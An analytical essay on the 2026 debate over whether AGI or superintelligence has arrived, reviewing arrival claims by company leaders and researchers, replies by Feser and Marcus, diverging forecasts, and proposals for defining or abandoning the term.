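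In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, describing their early experiments with GPT-4. They concluded that people could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Their definition of intelligence came from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. GPT-4 fell short of this definition because it stopped learning once its training ended. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

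In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the claim without hedging in an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They emphasized the word "general". Earlier programs each did one job, whereas a language model can discuss almost any topic and follow instructions for tasks its developers never planned. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was far less powerful than later computers. By this definition, a system can be AGI and still be bad at many things.

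The venture capital firm Sequoia offered a looser definition in early 2026, describing AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Briggs replies in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that a straight line drawn through some data points also "figures out" an answer for an input that wasn't among them. Sequoia meant something much harder, such as an agent that spends half an hour finding candidates for a job, but its definition doesn't specify how much figuring out is enough.

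Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived, including in March to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to R&D World, he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This is an odd threshold, because nearly every human would fail it and someone could pass by luck. Gubrud, apparently the first to use the term, also said in spring 2026 that AGI had arrived. Having used the term first doesn't give him authority over its current meaning, and his own definition is far more demanding than Huang's.

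At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

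Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's "AGI era" as a claim about history. The smartphone era began with phones that lacked most of what phones do today, and Astra might mark the start of an AGI era in the same way. This is a fair reading, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, since nobody can tell for years whether an era began in a particular month.

Claims that AGI has arrived also tend to rely on evidence from other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a different, more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The proof therefore doesn't show what Astra can do, though we may learn something about OpenAI from it.

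### The argument in *Nature*

The most carefully argued arrival claim appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego, concluded that current language models already have general intelligence. Going by the account that Erika Johnson wrote for their university, the argument runs roughly as follows:

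1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and individual people set the standard for "enough".
2. No individual person is perfect, can do every task or surpasses everyone else, so general intelligence can't require any of these things. It doesn't require a human kind of brain either.
3. We judge whether people have general intelligence by what they do, using increasingly demanding evidence.
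4. Leading language models converse adequately, perform at gold-medal level in academic olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

Chen and colleagues describe a still higher tier of evidence, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, but they don't require it because hardly any humans reach it.

The second premise is the best part of the argument. It rules out every definition that no human meets, and Chen and colleagues use it to answer particular objections. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories, and the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that nobody doubted the intelligence of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move.

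These answers are less convincing together than they are separately. Hawking was intelligent with hardly any control over his body, and a patient with severe amnesia can be intelligent without forming new memories. Neither example shows that a system could lack both abilities, along with whatever else is missing, and still qualify.

The third and fourth premises assume that evidence that works for people also works for machines. Chen and colleagues need a reason to think an olympiad medal shows as much about a machine that learned differently as it does about a person. Bergen himself says nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

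A *Nature* headline asked whether AI has "human-level intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026) objects mainly to the question, because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities and the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

### Feser's reply

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) attacks Chen and colleagues' first premise, their definition "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". He argues that this definition is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also finds it too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it. In his view, it therefore can't prove that a machine is intelligent, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellowish metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't dug up pyrite. Finally, he thinks that skill in mathematics or language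 results from intelligence but isn't what intelligence is, much as water's clarity results from its chemical composition.

Chen and colleagues could easily answer the charge of circularity. They list the areas they have in mind, including mathematics, science and practical reasoning, and could use that list in place of the word "cognitive", though they would then have to defend the list.

The comparison with pyrite helps Feser less than he thinks. Pyrite shatters under a hammer and gold flattens, so a miner can tell them apart by what they do. A perfect simulation of intelligence would pass every behavioural test, and a defender of behavioural definitions will ask what it fails to do. Feser answers that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He says that brain damage can block mathematical skill without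 removing intelligence, so the skill can't be its essence. But one of his readers pointed out that an injury can also stop a person from reasoning logically.

Feser's main argument compares AI with stage magic. However much Penn and Teller improved their act, it would never become real magic, because we know they use sleight of hand. He argues that computers likewise handle symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning, so better output is only better imitation. This is Searle's argument again, and it depends on the same disputed inference from what the parts of a system understand to what the whole understands. We also understand thinking much less well than we understand card tricks. Nobody has shown which feature of the brain produces understanding, so it isn't obvious that computers lack it. But if Feser is right, premises 3 and 4 don't matter, because no performance could establish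 the conclusion.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus and two colleagues also replied in *Nature*, and later published a longer version. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system copes with novelty and uncertainty. In one experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway. Someone who compared only the final ratings would have missed this difference.

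They also say that claims that AGI has arrived succeed only by weakening the term's original meaning. They treat defining AGI by economically useful work as a recent change, but Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military jobs. They also criticise definitions based only on behaviour while appealing to Legg and Hutter's formula, which is itself based only on behaviour.

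According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied that Huang's September post contained "no evidence and no definitions" and called it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He was more cautious about Astra itself. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his complaint that enthusiasts had early access to the model and sceptics did not. He also wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024.

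The bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage expects to come out ahead only if he thinks the chance of success is above 91 per cent. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus and Brundage say they drew the tasks from Marcus's criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans, which are two different standards.

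### November's claims of superintelligence

By the end of 2026 some prominent people were discussing *superintelligence* rather than AGI. The term usually means AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post neither identified the model he meant nor gave evidence. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". In December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of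 in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

LeCun replied to Musk that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about twenty hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who answered that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. In Chollet's terms, LeCun counted the teenager's experience of driving lessons but left out her priors. He still identified the gap in Musk's claim, because one proof, however difficult, is evidence of extraordinary ability in mathematics, while "superintelligence" covers almost everything else too. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial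 strategies in November's run of results.

The claim that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved can be checked in a way that "AGI has arrived" cannot, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof and who decides. The first version of the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and that all the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof, and mathematicians may take a long time to understand it.

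### How the wording moves the date

Forecasts also use different standards for AGI. The Metaculus questions use named tests. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panels of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about a much more demanding standard. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and Aguilera Briones still quotes the results in his 2026 preprint.

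| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including the SAT and an Atari game | About 1,800 users of the site, to July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 users of the site, to July 2026 | October 2032 |
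| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
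| AI Impacts, "full automation of labour" | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Newspapers could call any of these dates "the date of AGI", and they span 88 years. Part of that range is unrelated to definitions, because different people answered at different times. Timing alone can matter a great deal. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a median forecast of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, and the median fell to 2047 when the same question was asked a year later. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had also not seen the models of 2026.

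The last two rows are the best evidence that wording matters by itself. AI Impacts randomly split one group in half and asked each half a different question, so the 69-year gap can't come from who answered or when. It can't reflect a sensible difference in difficulty either, because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Perhaps "every occupation" made people think of particular jobs, such as nursing, that they find hard to imagine a machine doing.

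The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look earlier than they should because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80 per cent, so the date with an even chance must be later. The two dates of 2047 in the table agree by coincidence, since the AI Impacts definition includes physical work and the other mostly leaves it out.

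In late 2026, Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reports. He and the expert panel may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or mean different things by "AGI", or both, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

### When is it fair to change the test?

People who believe AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by replacing a test as soon as a machine passes it. Forrester accuses Marcus of this. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, then cited the ten tasks in his bet when Huang made his announcement.

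Doubting a test because something unexpected has passed it can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is intelligent, and an unrelated 20 per cent chance that a certain test is poor. An intelligent system always passes. An unintelligent one passes only if the test is poor. The system then passes. It would have done so with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, so her new estimates should be

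$$P(\text{intelligent} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1}{0.28} \approx 36\%$$

$$P(\text{poor test} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2}{0.28} \approx 71\%$$

She should now think that the test is probably poor, but also that the system is more than three times as likely to be intelligent as she thought. It is evasive for a sceptic to draw only the first conclusion, and an enthusiast who draws only the second is ignoring the obvious possibility that the test is poor.

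Priya can go further by examining how the system passed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Engineers knew how it chose its moves and could see that the method was no use for anything else. Anyone who had agreed with Hofstadter could therefore fairly drop chess as a test, though honesty would require admitting they had been wrong about it.

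A good reason for rejecting a test usually applies to more than the system that has just passed it. The imitation test looks poor partly because ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, which would be a problem whatever GPT-4.5 had scored. It also helps to apply the new test to people. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but Chen and colleagues would answer that humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and we don't think less of human intelligence because of it.

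The charge against Marcus is only half right. He and Brundage fixed the ten tasks almost two years before Astra appeared, and nearly a year before *A Definition of AGI*, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. But nearly every human would fail eight of them, which makes them a poor test of the claim that a machine has reached ordinary human generality. The battery in *A Definition of AGI* would be a much better one.

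Enthusiasts also change the standard for AGI, by making it easier to meet. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at paid work, but Bauschard recounts that by September 2026 Brockman was describing it as more of a mission or spiritual concept, which provides no test that a system could fail.

### Four things to do about the word

The simplest response is to keep several definitions and say which one is in use. Ethan Mollick did this in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, his review of Claude Fable 5.2 on One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and admitted that this leaves out most actual jobs. He then set the model some hard tasks. It designed a plausible business and wrote a clever research paper, but the paper was 182 pages long because the model never cut anything, and its first version of a poetry course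 was accurate but joyless. It didn't notice either problem. Mollick concluded that it was "almost" AGI. Readers who prefer another definition can still use his observations. The drawback is that headline writers are likely to drop the definition and keep only "almost AGI".

A second response comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who described in 1950 how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a precise one that serves a particular purpose better. He called this *explication*. The new concept should be exact, simple, useful for stating general laws, and reasonably close to the old one. His example was "fish". People who once called whales fish hadn't misunderstood the word, but zoologists found that cold-blooded animals with gills have a great deal in common, so a narrower concept limited to those animals supports more generalisations.

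Aguilera Briones draws on this tradition when he asks what a concept of AGI would have to do, instead of what AGI really is. An employment ministry might want it to measure the share of current wages that machines could earn, while a safety regulator might want it to identify systems that can carry out AI research without supervision. These two concepts would apply to different systems, so separate names would be clearer. If both agencies kept "AGI", they would repeat Boring's mistake with "intelligence", and the public would read the everyday meaning into both.

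On a third view, the argument is permanent. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy. People keep disagreeing about how to apply these concepts, even though none of them is confused. Calling something a democracy praises it as well as describing it. Democracy also has several parts, such as elections and civil liberties, and reasonable people weigh them differently. Gallie's other conditions include that the rival users all trace the concept back to an exemplar they accept.

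Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several of these features, but he doesn't decide whether it has an agreed exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Chen and colleagues use people as one. Aguilera Briones's main prediction is that more evidence about what systems can do won't end the dispute, and for this "intelligence" needs to have only some of the features.

That prediction seems right for the dispute between behavioural and process definitions, since Searle would still ask whether a machine understood even if it outperformed everyone at every task. It is less convincing for disputes among people who all judge by behaviour. Nearly all of them would be satisfied by a machine that could do every job, learn every skill and assemble the model car. They disagree now largely because current systems meet only some of their standards.

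The fourth response is to stop using the term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement among researchers who want different things. They say it also makes choices about values look like technical questions and lets people put off deciding what a system is for. They want researchers to set specific goals, accept that there will be several, and let more people help choose them. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that crossing a threshold of capability wouldn't bring sudden effects, because businesses and institutions take years to adopt a technology. In their view, an announcement of AGI would not mark an unmistakable event, as the first nuclear explosion did, and would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

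Altman seems to agree with part of this. According to Information Age, he has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and says that people at OpenAI talk more about a continuous ramp of superintelligence. But replacing AGI with superintelligence would restart the same argument, because superintelligence is also vague and has no agreed threshold. Some contracts and laws will also still need a trigger, whatever term they use.

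### Who gains from each threshold

A low threshold suits companies that sell AI and the people who invest in them. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Huang credited Astra in the same post in which he promised another 400,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The financial motive for such claims may be stronger than their effect, since Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reported that the stock market didn't react to Huang's announcement.

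Others gain from a high threshold or a late date. Microsoft once had good reason to want one, because its licence excluded anything OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. A company that expects new rules to apply to AGI would prefer its products not to qualify. ARC Prize asks the public for donations to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and would have less to do if it announced that the gap had closed. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and it probably matters more to him than $2,000.

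None of this shows that anybody is wrong, since people can have good evidence or be careless whether or not they have a stake in the verdict. Aguilera Briones compares a definition from a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but is still a bad choice as a public standard. He therefore wants anyone who adopts a definition to ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later.

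Brockman's "AGI era" does badly on these questions. OpenAI stands to gain, outsiders have no criterion to check, and leaving the decision to users means nobody certifies anything. ARC Prize does better because it published its scoring rule and ran the Astra tests itself, though it also writes the games and decides when a new version is needed.

These questions matter most to governments that had no part in writing the definitions. Aguilera Briones, who works in Mexico, argues that such countries need institutions able to challenge a threshold set abroad, check systems against it and revise it publicly. If a country's law refers to "AGI" without defining it, its courts may have to use a definition from a foreign company with a financial interest in the answer.
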